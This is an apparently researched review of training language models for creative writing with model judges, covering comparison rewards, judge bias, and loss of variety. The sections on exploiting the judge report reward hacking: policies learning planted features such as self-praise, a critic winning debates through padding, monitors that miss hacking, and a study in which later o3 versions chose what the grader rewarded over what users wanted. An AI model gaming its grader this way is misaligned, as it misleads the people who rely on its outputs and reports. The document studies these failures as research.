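Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Writing-RL*, took their comparison texts from outside the policy being trained. For each prompt, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen-Plus and the untrained policy, and ranked them with a model that grades writing. The policy first had to beat the weakest answer. After a single win, even a lucky one, it faced the next answer up in the ranking when that prompt came up again. The reference never moved back to a weaker answer.

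The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 with 7 to 14 billion parameters that had already been trained on examples of long-form writing. Qwen-Plus was the training judge and gave 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. For some prompts it used the MT-Bench criteria, including helpfulness, depth and creativity, with an added rule that severely repetitive texts lose. For the others it used criteria written for each prompt.

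Qwen-Plus agreed with human annotators on 75% of 300 pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed on 82%, but it cost more, and the team wanted to keep the GPT and Claude models for testing. The 75% is weaker evidence of literary taste than it seems, because the annotators were instructed to focus on correct content and proper use of any source material, which are easier to agree on than whether an ending works.

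Lei and colleagues always put the policy's text second because they expected the judge to favour the first text and wanted the policy to overcome that disadvantage. Using one order also halved the number of calls, and judging cost only about $54 per training run. A fixed order is fair between the policy's own texts, since they all have the same handicap. But tests on school essays and summaries have shown that position bias changes direction with the kind of text. If Qwen-Plus favoured the second text on some prompts, the policy would have won too easily there and moved up too soon.

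The trained models improved on all three benchmarks. These are the scores before and after training, out of 100:

| Policy | WritingBench | EQ-Bench creative writing | LongBench-Write |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 → 87.2 | 70.2 → 73.2 | 92.6 → 93.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.0 → 88.3 | 79.3 → 83.2 | 93.8 → 94.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.8 → 87.1 | 77.7 → 82.7 | 90.7 → 92.1 |

The choice of reference text strongly affected the model's score. With one fixed reference per prompt, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 86.8 on WritingBench when the references were its own earlier texts, and 87.0 when they came from Qwen-Plus. When every reference was the best available answer, it scored 82.5, lower than before training. It rarely won against such strong texts, so the reward rarely distinguished its better attempts from its worse ones.

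Training with comparisons also beat training with separate marks in this study, by 87.0 to 84.5 on WritingBench. However, only the comparing judge was given a good reference answer to the same prompt. Some of the advantage may come from that reference, and a fairer test would have given it to both judges.

Lei and colleagues separated the training judge from the test judges more carefully than most, but the separation is incomplete for WritingBench. The model that marks its answers also chose the training prompts and put the references in order, so its preferences helped to shape the training even though it never supplied the reward. The gains on EQ-Bench are therefore better evidence. Annotators also compared texts for 100 prompts and chose the trained models' texts more often than those of the best models trained only on examples.

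### A yes-or-no judge for greetings

Training doesn't always require comparisons. Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write Chinese greetings, such as messages for the Spring Festival or for a friend's new car. The judge read one greeting at a time and gave a reward of 1 if it was good and 0 if it wasn't.

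To develop the judge's instruction, one model wrote bad greetings that were meant to pass as good, and a second model tried to catch them. The program revised the second model's instruction whenever that model missed a bad greeting or misjudged a real greeting with a known label. The training judge used the final version.

The rival reward was a scalar model trained on 7,896 preference pairs. To produce these pairs, one model argued for each greeting and another against it, a third decided, and a fourth checked the decision. This system told popular greetings from unpopular ones with 87.6% accuracy, slightly better than the yes-or-no judge's 85.5%. The yes-or-no judge approved nearly all the popular greetings but also about 27% of the unpopular ones.

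Twenty-two trained evaluators then scored the policies' greetings on language, creativity, emotional effect, cultural fit and richness of content. All were company employees or interns from outside the research team. The table shows the share of greetings that passed.

| Training | Popular occasions | Ordinary occasions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Examples only | 90.0% | 86.2% |
| Yes-or-no judge | 95.0% | 92.4% |
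| Examples, then scalar reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |
| Examples, then yes-or-no judge | 93.0% | 90.2% |

The yes-or-no judge narrowly came first in both columns. The percentages are all consistent with tests of 500 greetings, which would make its lead over the scalar model two greetings on popular occasions and six on ordinary ones. Either lead could easily be due to chance. The evaluators' average scores differ more clearly, particularly for creativity, where the yes-or-no judge's policy got 2.65 out of 3 and the scalar model's got 2.42.

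The yes-or-no judge has a more practical advantage in that it worked without any examples of good greetings, whereas training with the scalar model failed to converge unless the policy had first learned from examples. Wei and colleagues conclude that the yes-or-no judge is the better choice, which seems right for greetings. A greeting is a sentence or two with a clear purpose, so a pass-or-fail judgement may be enough. But if a policy's stories are all competent, a judge that approves nearly all of them would give almost no training signal.

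### A judge trained on screenwriters' preferences

The best human evidence on stories comes from *Rewarding Creativity* (January 2026), in which Li, Lei and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue a story from character profiles, an outline and the plot so far. The model had already been trained on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and some 5,000 excerpts from published novels.

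The judge was a separate 32-billion-parameter model. It wrote an analysis of two continuations, covering coherence, originality, emotional engagement, fidelity to the outline and consistency of character, and then chose one. As in Writing-Zero, the comparison text was picked at random from the policy's own group of outputs, and the reward was 1 or −1.

On 500 pairs that professional screenwriters had judged, this judge agreed with them 68.3% of the time, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4, 60.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.1% for a scalar reward model of the same size as the judge. The judge was trained partly on more than 4,000 pairs labelled by screenwriters and partly on pairs on which several strong language models agreed. The second set may have passed on preferences that the strong models share, even where screenwriters would disagree. An appendix describes the preference data as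 coming from machines, which is hard to reconcile with the main text.

Annotators then compared stories for 300 new prompts:

| Opponent | Trained model won | Tie | Trained model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model before reinforcement learning | 72.4% | 10.1% | 17.5% |
| Same model, scalar reward | 66.8% | 12.3% | 20.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% | 15.5% | 25.4% |

Human judges preferred the policy's writing by large margins. The win over Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most impressive, although the policy, unlike Gemini, had trained on exactly this kind of task.

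The comparison with the scalar reward needs more care because the training procedure also differed. The full method gave extra weight to some results, for example when the model had been confident and wrong. To isolate the effect of the reward, Li and colleagues trained another policy with the same procedure but the scalar reward, and annotators preferred the full system 62.7% of the time. But the scalar model agreed with screenwriters only 54.1% of the time, which is barely better than chance. The result shows that a judge with some ability to assess stories provides a better reward than one with almost none. LitBench's scalar model, which agreed with Reddit votes 78% of the time, would have been a much stronger baseline.

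### Separate checks alongside the verdict

All these rewards reduce a text to a single verdict on its quality. That verdict tends to reflect the judge's general impression, so a story can win while ignoring part of the request. If a prompt asks for a story without dialogue, the judge may still choose a livelier one full of dialogue.

RLMR, a 2025 training method by Liao, Zhang and colleagues, adds a separate check that the text followed its instructions, leaving the writing judge to assess quality. This division is sensible for requirements with a definite answer, such as length, format or a required character. But the judge still combines the qualities that are hardest to separate, such as originality and detail, in a single verdict.

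Someone also has to decide how much the check should count. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, use checks for length and planning, and their numbers show what is at stake. A text gets 2 if it beats another text from the group and −2 if it loses. The program subtracts 5 if a long piece lacks a written plan or a short piece has one, and up to 5 more for a text of the wrong length. A long story that wins but has no plan gets

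2 − 5 = −3,

which is less than a planned story gets for losing. The planning check therefore always overrules the judge. The length check overrules it only when the penalty is greater than 4.

Large penalties also weaken the judge's influence on the other texts. In a group of six with three winners and three losers, the winners have an advantage of 1 and the losers −1. If one of the losers also lacks a plan, its reward drops to −7 and the standard deviation grows. The winners' advantage then falls to about 0.86 and that of the other two losers rises to −0.35, so the gap between them shrinks from 2 to 1.2. The policy mostly learns to write a plan at first, and the judge's preference regains its full effect only once the policy does so reliably.

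The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. The judge was another Qwen3 model, fine-tuned on about 43,000 LitBench pairs and 6,000 pairs of greetings. It compared two finished texts, without their plans, on criteria written for the prompt. For a wedding message, these were emotional resonance, originality, conciseness, cultural fit and beauty of language. Each text had its own opponent, chosen at random from the group, so one bad reference couldn't distort all six results as it could in Writing-Zero.

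Training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's WritingBench score from 77.1 to 82.4, and its score on literature and art from 73.7 to 80.8. The share of its greetings rated excellent rose from 68.0% to 93.6%. The smaller models improved too. The model also got better at telling when a task needs a plan. Wei and colleagues call this ability "emergent", but it looks like an ordinary result of training, because the reward directly penalised the wrong choice.

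No human readers assessed the trained models. The yes-or-no system from the team's earlier study rated the greetings, and the training judge had learned from greeting preferences collected for that same study. The two judges may therefore favour the same kinds of greetings. The WritingBench judge is more independent, but it also gave a high score to the model that wrote gibberish.

### Criteria that change during training

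A judge could also change its criteria as the policy improves. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) describes a method in which the judge compares pairs of the policy's own texts and gradually adds criteria. The method needs no new data, human labels or stronger model as a teacher. It relies on the idea that a model can often recognise the better of two stories even if it couldn't have written it.

The changing criteria are meant to make reward hacking harder, since a trick that earns a high reward under one set of criteria may not work under the next. The policy kept improving past 1,000 training steps, while other methods stalled or collapsed within a few hundred. Human readers preferred its stories to those of the untrained model about 70% of the time.

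That is a substantial gain for a method without outside help. But the untrained model is a weak baseline, and the 70% alone doesn't show how much the changing criteria contributed. Measuring that would require comparing the policy with one trained for equally long on the full list of criteria from the start.

### Testing with a judge of similar taste

If training works, a policy's score from its training judge will rise, because training selects texts that judge prefers. The score may rise because the stories are better, because they suit that judge's particular preferences, or both.

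The measured improvement can depend heavily on the judge. Suppose that training improves a policy's stories by 0.2 on the Bradley–Terry scale in a way that everyone values. It also makes them more ornate, which adds 0.8 for the training judge, 0.4 for a second judge that likes ornament half as much, and nothing on average for readers.

| Who compares the trained and untrained policies | Lead | Share preferring the trained policy |
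|---|---|---|
| Training judge | 1.0 | 73% |
| Second judge | 0.6 | 65% |
| Readers | 0.2 | 55% |

Using a different judge for the test reduces the exaggeration but doesn't remove it, because language models share preferences. The 14 judges, for example, all disagreed with annotators about Chinese promotional writing. If readers disliked the ornament even slightly, they could prefer the untrained policy while results from both judges showed a clear improvement.

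The clearest evidence that an independent judge can also be fooled comes from the Writing-Zero experiment. The WritingBench judge had no part in the training, yet it scored a model whose output was largely unreadable gibberish higher than Writing-Zero.

In the greetings study, the yes-or-no judge used in training was only slightly more lenient than the human evaluators. It passed 96.6% of the greetings its policy wrote for popular occasions, and the humans passed 95.0%. For ordinary occasions, the figures were 93.4% and 92.4%. This is somewhat reassuring, but nearly every greeting passed, which left little room for a difference. A greeting also gives a policy fewer ways than a story does to raise a judge's score while making the text worse for readers.

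When Lei and colleagues replaced Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the training judge, the policy's average score hardly changed, at 84.3 instead of 84.5. The gain therefore doesn't depend on one model's peculiarities, but it could still depend on qualities that both models rate highly. In the paper's example of an improved poem, rusted iron bends into a crescent moon, moss weaves lines of longitude and latitude, and oil tanks turn into whale vertebrae. Many readers would agree that it is better than the other poem, which repeats that a barren land is an emblem of life, humanity and society. But the improved poem also has the dense imagery that Surge AI's writers criticised in stories that judges had ranked highly.

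A high win rate can also mislead because it measures how consistently the judge prefers one model's texts, not how much better they are. If training added one pleasing detail to every story, the judge might choose the trained model's stories nearly every time, even though a reader would barely notice the change.

The table separates the gains that human readers confirmed from those that rest on judges or reward models.

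| Confirmed by | Trained model | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | Writing-R1, Jia and colleagues | its starting model | 47 wins, 106 ties, 13 losses |
| Human readers | Writing-RL, Lei and colleagues | best models trained on examples | more wins than losses on 100 prompts |
| Human readers | greetings model, Wei and colleagues | untrained model | 95.0% passed, against 57.6% |
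| Human readers | story model, Li and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.1% wins, 25.4% losses |
| Human readers | *Rubric Curriculum RL* | untrained model | preferred about 70% of the time |
| Judges only | Writing-Zero, Jia and colleagues | untrained model | 3.84, against 1.23 |
| Judges only | UniCreative (8B), Wei and colleagues | untrained model | 82.4, against 77.1 |

Only two of the five human results, those for the story model and *Rubric Curriculum RL*, are about stories alone. The prompts for Writing-R1 and Writing-RL also covered practical writing, where a text can be better because it is more useful. Most of the opponents are earlier versions of the same model, so beating them shows that training helped, but not that comparisons were the best way to train. Two of the studies that used comparisons had human readers test them directly against a scalar reward. Writing-R1's lead was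 small enough to be due to chance. The story model's lead was much larger, but the scores from its scalar reward hardly matched screenwriters' judgements at all.

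## Exploiting the judge and loss of variety

It is hard to tell how much of a policy's rising score comes from exploiting an ordinary judge, because nobody can measure a story's true quality directly. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by giving a judge a fault they chose and checking whether the policy learned to exploit it.

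### A judge with a planted fault

They start from a simple model of the judge:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise averages out over many texts, so training can raise the average score only by raising true quality or the bias term. They define reward hacking as a rise in the bias term while true quality stays level or falls.

To observe the terms separately, they used two judges, both running on Qwen3.5-27B. One scored each answer against a list of requirements (a rubric), and the other gave a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a planted feature. The planted features were certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed layout. They trained the policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, with GRPO on the sum of the rubric score and the bonus, and used the rubric score alone as a proxy for true quality. The training tasks were following detailed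 instructions and answering health questions, not creative writing.

The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. The table gives the training step at which this began, defined as the point when the two scores had clearly separated and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

| Planted preference | Instructions: start | Instructions: odds ratio | Health: start | Health: odds ratio |
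|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain words | step 116 | 1.09 | step 91 | 0.91 |
| Blessings | never | – | step 68 | 1.02 |
| Self-praise | step 478 | 0.53 | step 460 | 0.57 |
| Fixed layout | step 301 | 0.86 | never | – |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers in the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means that good answers had the feature more often than bad ones. In both tasks, hacking began sooner when the ratio was higher. Three runs per task is a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that training reinforces whatever good answers have in common, so a feature that accompanies quality spreads before the policy has any separate incentive to use it. By the same reasoning, a judge's bias toward metaphor would be exploited early in fiction, since many good stories contain metaphors.

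Once hacking began, it spread faster when the policy could easily produce the feature. In five of the six runs, the share of answers with the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps. The exception was the fixed layout, which the untrained model produced only 66% of the time when asked for it directly, compared with 95% to 100% for the other features. A larger bonus made hacking start earlier but hardly changed how fast it then spread.

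The self-praise bonus clearly damaged performance on the tasks themselves. On the health benchmark, the policy scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted fault, and 36.1 after training with the bonus. The same three policies scored 4.5, 4.1 and 3.3 on WritingBench, the only writing test in the study. Results were mixed on Arena-Hard, which uses comparisons. After the instruction-following runs, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the one trained without a planted fault scored 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the comparing judge happened to favour the exploited style, but after the health runs the self-praising policy scored lower than the one trained without a planted fault.

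The setup is simpler than real training. The score used to represent true quality comes from a language model, which has its own faults. The planted bonus is also either applied in full or not at all, whereas a real judge's bias toward ornate prose probably grows with the amount of it.

The team also tested whether an AI agent could find the start of hacking from the training logs. The agent saw the prompts, the answers and the total score, but not how the score was split between quality and bonus. Across six runs, the best version's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps, 82 of them in the layout run, where the change was gradual. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed the hacking entirely in three of the six runs. A single answer may look fine, and the trick shows only when early and late answers are compared. The same comparison would be easy to make for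 fiction, by reading the policy's stories from step 50 next to those from step 500. The results cover only runs in which hacking occurred, so they don't show the false alarm rate.

### What exploitation looks like in prose

In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) list wordiness, flattery, excessive politeness and formatting as the most common tricks. They argue that these are the features that remain when a complicated preference is reduced to a single number. These features are also easier to produce than real improvements.

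The clearest evidence from training is for padding. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model at Google DeepMind to solve mathematics problems and to act as a critic that argues a solution is wrong. Without a word limit, the critic's arguments grew much longer, and it soon won almost every case because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from explaining subtler points.

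Self-praise is documented too. Besides their own planted case, Wang, Hao and colleagues cite several training projects, including Writing-Zero, that ran into length bias, self-praise or a flattering tone. A story has little room for self-praise, but a policy can add a note praising how well the story meets the request.

The evidence is weaker for faults of a more literary kind. The PPR-GDE model gave a repetitive reply as Li Bai after training on comparisons, but the variety bonus may have contributed. Surge AI's overwritten story has stacked metaphors, and the romance that EQ-Bench's judge criticised has a stock ending, but no evidence links either text to a particular training reward. Because judges prefer completeness, training is likely to produce over-explained stories, but this has not been documented.

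### Whether comparisons are harder to exploit

The argument for pairwise comparisons is that a judge that gives no scores can't inflate them, and that the text each output is compared against improves along with the policy. Writing-Zero avoided the gibberish that its scalar-reward counterpart produced, but the two differed in more than whether the judge compared texts or scored them.

A policy can exploit separate judgements, as Kenton and colleagues found on mathematics. In their basic setup, a weaker model judged one solution at a time, and the reward was the share of eight votes that called it correct. The reward kept rising while accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model of quality, bias and noise would predict this, because using eight votes removes much of the noise. The policy hacked an even weaker judge sooner. None of these runs used pairwise comparisons as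 the reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether comparisons would have been harder to exploit.

Adding the critic helped. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on the correct answers. A critic could also point out that a story explains its own ending, but these results don't show whether a judge would give that the right weight.

The evidence against comparisons comes from tests that involved no training. Tripathi and colleagues tested judges on answers rewritten to be assertive, wordy or flattering. The rewrites reversed comparisons far more often than marks, and the rate was nearly the same for each style, so the weakness isn't specific to one. *The Comparative Trap* (2024) found that comparing texts made judges more susceptible to their own biases on LLMBar's deliberately misleading pairs. In a manual reading of 100 wrong verdicts,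 it also found cases where the judge reasoned correctly but chose the wrong text.

One reason to expect this is that having to name a winner can amplify a slight bias. Suppose that two stories are equally good, but one has an extra metaphor and the judge is slightly biased towards metaphors. On a scale from 1 to 10, the bias is usually too small to change the mark, and both stories get 7. If the judge has to name a winner, the bias is the only basis for choosing, so it may pick the story with the extra metaphor every time. That story then gets a reward of 1 and the other gets −1. Marks with decimals lose the advantage of whole-number marks, because they can differ slightly and GRPO enlarges small gaps when it divides by the standard deviation.

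Training a scalar model on comparisons doesn't avoid the problem. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) describes how such a model learns to reward whatever the preferred texts happen to share. If most of them agree with the user, for example, it learns to reward agreement. The paper adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss when scores correlate with listed features, such as length or tone. This made the reward models more accurate on unfamiliar data, but someone has to list the features first. For fiction, a penalty on tone would also remove some of what readers value from the reward.

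The tests without training suggest that comparisons are easier to exploit through style than separate marks. The main exception is text written deliberately to fool a judge, which earlier work found more effective against marks. A training experiment that changed only whether the judge compared texts or marked them separately would be stronger evidence than these tests.

### Learning what the grader wants

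A policy can exploit a judge without representing the judge at all. If ornate stories receive higher rewards, training makes ornate writing more likely. But a capable model could also learn the more general habit of inferring what its grader rewards and producing it.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested for reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run that the grader rewarded one thing and that users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader rewarded.

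If a writing policy acquired the same habit, it might explain an ending because it expected the judge to reward that, even when the reader had asked for an open one. Replacing the judge halfway through training wouldn't remove the habit, because the policy would look for what the new judge rewards instead. The experiment doesn't show that writing policies behave this way, because it covers only one model and the researchers supplied that model's beliefs about the grader. A writing policy would have to infer the judge's preferences from rewards alone.

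### Loss of variety under a perfect judge

Even an unbiased judge can lead a policy to write the same kind of story every time. Suppose a policy answers the prompt about the borrowed ladder with three kinds of story, equally often: one stops before the discovery, one explains it, and one is a comedy. A perfect judge scores them 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75. If training maximises the reward alone, the policy ends up writing only the first kind.

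The penalty that keeps the policy close to the original model softens this. In the ideal case, training leads to

new share ∝ old share × e^(reward / β),

where β is the weight of the penalty. With β at 0.1, the three kinds end up with 41%, 34% and 25% of the stories. With β at 0.01, the shares are 88%, 12% and under 1%.

Comparisons make the narrowing worse. A perfect judge always prefers the first kind to the second, so win rates reflect their order but not how close they are in quality. Against the original mixture, the three kinds would win 83%, 50% and 17% of the time. With those win rates as rewards, the first kind makes up 96% of the output even under the stronger penalty (β = 0.1).

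The judge can't detect a loss of variety because it sees only two texts at a time, so a hundred nearly identical stories can each win their comparison fairly. This matters little to someone who asks for one story and gets the best kind, but a reader who asks again, or other people who send similar prompts, will get nearly the same story.

Real judges also add arbitrary preferences. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of a large set of replies to open-ended requests, many of them creative. Judges and reward models followed the human ratings less closely when the replies were of similar quality or when readers disagreed about them. Two stories that readers like equally should get the same reward. If a judge consistently prefers one kind, it pushes the policy towards that kind even though readers don't like it more.

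### How alike the texts are

In the same study, 25 models each wrote 50 replies to each of 100 requests. A program scored how similar the replies were in meaning, much as PPR-GDE's variety bonus does, with 1 as the highest score. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity was above 0.8. Replies by different models were also alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two versions of Qwen once produced the same motto word for word. Asking several companies' models for a story may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

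*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers need a better point of comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of replies to unrelated requests, which is about 0.11, but any two texts on the same subject are far more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of the pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So there is real sameness, but the raw scores exaggerate it.

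Counting ideas measures variety more clearly. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the 750 replies compared it to a river. The figure was 90.2% among the replies they could re-examine from the original study. However, people have called time a river since antiquity, and neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

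*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) provides a human baseline for variety in stories. It compared sets of four stories written for the same Reddit prompt and found that the human stories were far more varied than those by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. The human stories in a set would usually have different authors, while each model wrote all four of its own. The comparison is a fair test of how varied the stories would be for four readers, though it is a hard standard for a single writer.

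Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) give an example of this sameness in *Verbalized Sampling*. They asked for a story starting with the words "Without a goodbye". In all three sample stories, a woman named Elara has vanished, her side of the bed is cold, and a man named Liam is left behind. Each opening is competent, and a judge comparing any two could pick the better one without being shown the third.

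### Familiar text and human preferences

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the human preferences behind the training. People tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so they may prefer the more typical of two equally good texts. To represent this, the study adds a term to the reward:

reward = true quality + α × ln(probability of the text under the original model)

For texts of equal quality, the ideal result of training is then

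new share ∝ (old share)^(1 + α/β).

If three equally good kinds of story start with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, raising the shares to an exponent of 3 and rescaling them to sum to 100% gives 78%, 17% and 5%. A slight preference for typical stories can therefore remove most of the variety when the penalty β is small.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used 6,874 pairs of chatbot answers that human raters had marked as equally correct. The more predictable answer tended to get a higher rating for helpfulness, which gave an α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on the model that supplied the probabilities. This supports the idea, but the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised, and raters would then be right to prefer it. The same doubt applies to judges of fiction, whose marks also fall as the wording becomes less predictable.

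Comparing the stages of training suggests that learning from preferences causes only part of the loss of variety. Poems by a 70-billion-parameter model scored 45.4% for variety before training on examples, 20.8% after it, and 10.8% after DPO, where 100% is the greatest possible variety. Most of the loss therefore came before the model had learned from any comparisons. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) followed story continuations through a similar series of stages and found that variation fell at every stage, on every measure used.

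### Remedies and what they cost

The easiest remedy is to change the prompt and leave the model as it is. Verbalized Sampling has the model write five responses and state the probability of each. This made creative texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied by an automatic measure. Human raters also scored the variety of story pairs from 1 to 4. Stories requested one at a time scored 2.74, those from a plain list of five scored 2.76, and those from a list with probabilities scored 3.06. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01, so the plain list provided nearly all the benefit.

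The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. More elaborate versions, such as having the model reason first, raised quality in the larger models. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored the quality, and a judge biased towards familiar text may penalise the unusual stories the method is meant to produce.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found that Verbalized Sampling had little advantage over asking for a plain list. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o's coverage with up to 100 answers was 92.8% with a plain list prompt and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. Such questions are very different from fiction, but a plain list prompt is an obvious first thing to try.

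Rewording the request also helps. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative wordings, one of which told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable metaphors to about 34%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the team didn't measure quality.

Chung and colleagues instead changed the training by multiplying the DPO loss by a weight that depends on how unusual the winning story is. For example, if four stories for one prompt have average distances from the others of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, subtracting the smallest distance and rescaling so that the weights add up to four gives weights of 0, 1, 1 and 2. A pair won by the most typical story then has no effect on training, while a pair won by the most unusual one counts twice as much as in ordinary DPO.

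The winners came from Reddit votes, not a model judge, and a reward model trained on those votes measured quality. The Decoder, in *Midjourney develops new method to improve LLMs creative writing range*, reports a 23% gain in variety and a 5% loss in quality. Five of the paper's authors also compared sets of four story summaries without knowing which model had written them. They found the new method's sets more varied than ordinary DPO's in 62% of cases and less varied in 26%. They thought the new method's set had the best story in 50% of cases and DPO's in 34%, a difference that could be due to chance. Quality fell when there were only four stories per prompt, probably because too many winners then had a weight of zero. A minimum weight of 0.1 fixed this but reduced the gain in variety.

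*Diverse, not Short* selects preference pairs for variety and quality while keeping lengths equal, so the policy can't meet the training objective by changing length. The method needed only 3,000 pairs. The table lists the measured downsides, though the studies used different scales.

| Remedy | Change in variety | Change in quality |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues | 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied | some loss with the basic version, less in larger models |
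| Reworded requests, Schaeffer and colleagues | most common idea down from 48% to about 34% | not measured |
| Weighted DPO, Chung and colleagues | up 23% | down 5% |
| *Diverse, not Short* | substantial gain | from a minor loss to a gain |
| PPR-GDE's variety bonus | 1.84 to 2.27 clusters of meaning | 2.81 to 2.60 out of 5 |

Other methods reward variety across a group of texts or change the model before reinforcement learning begins. *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) rewards both quality and how much the texts in a group differ. For two texts with similarity s, a standard measure of difference is 1 − s², which is 0.75 at a similarity of 0.5 and 0.19 at 0.9. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) gives the base model further training on creative texts before reinforcement learning. This loses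 the ability to follow instructions, so the method adds back an adjustable share of the difference between the instruction-trained model and the base model.

Most of these results are based on differences in wording or general meaning, which may miss similarities that a reader would notice. For example, two stories with different characters, settings and phrasing can both begin with a disappearance and end in acceptance. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* examined two deeper patterns, a story's emotional arc and how it opens. Both became less varied even when the training was designed to preserve variety. A judge that compared sets of stories, as Chung's evaluators did, could be told to look for such patterns, but it would have to read eight stories for each verdict instead of two.
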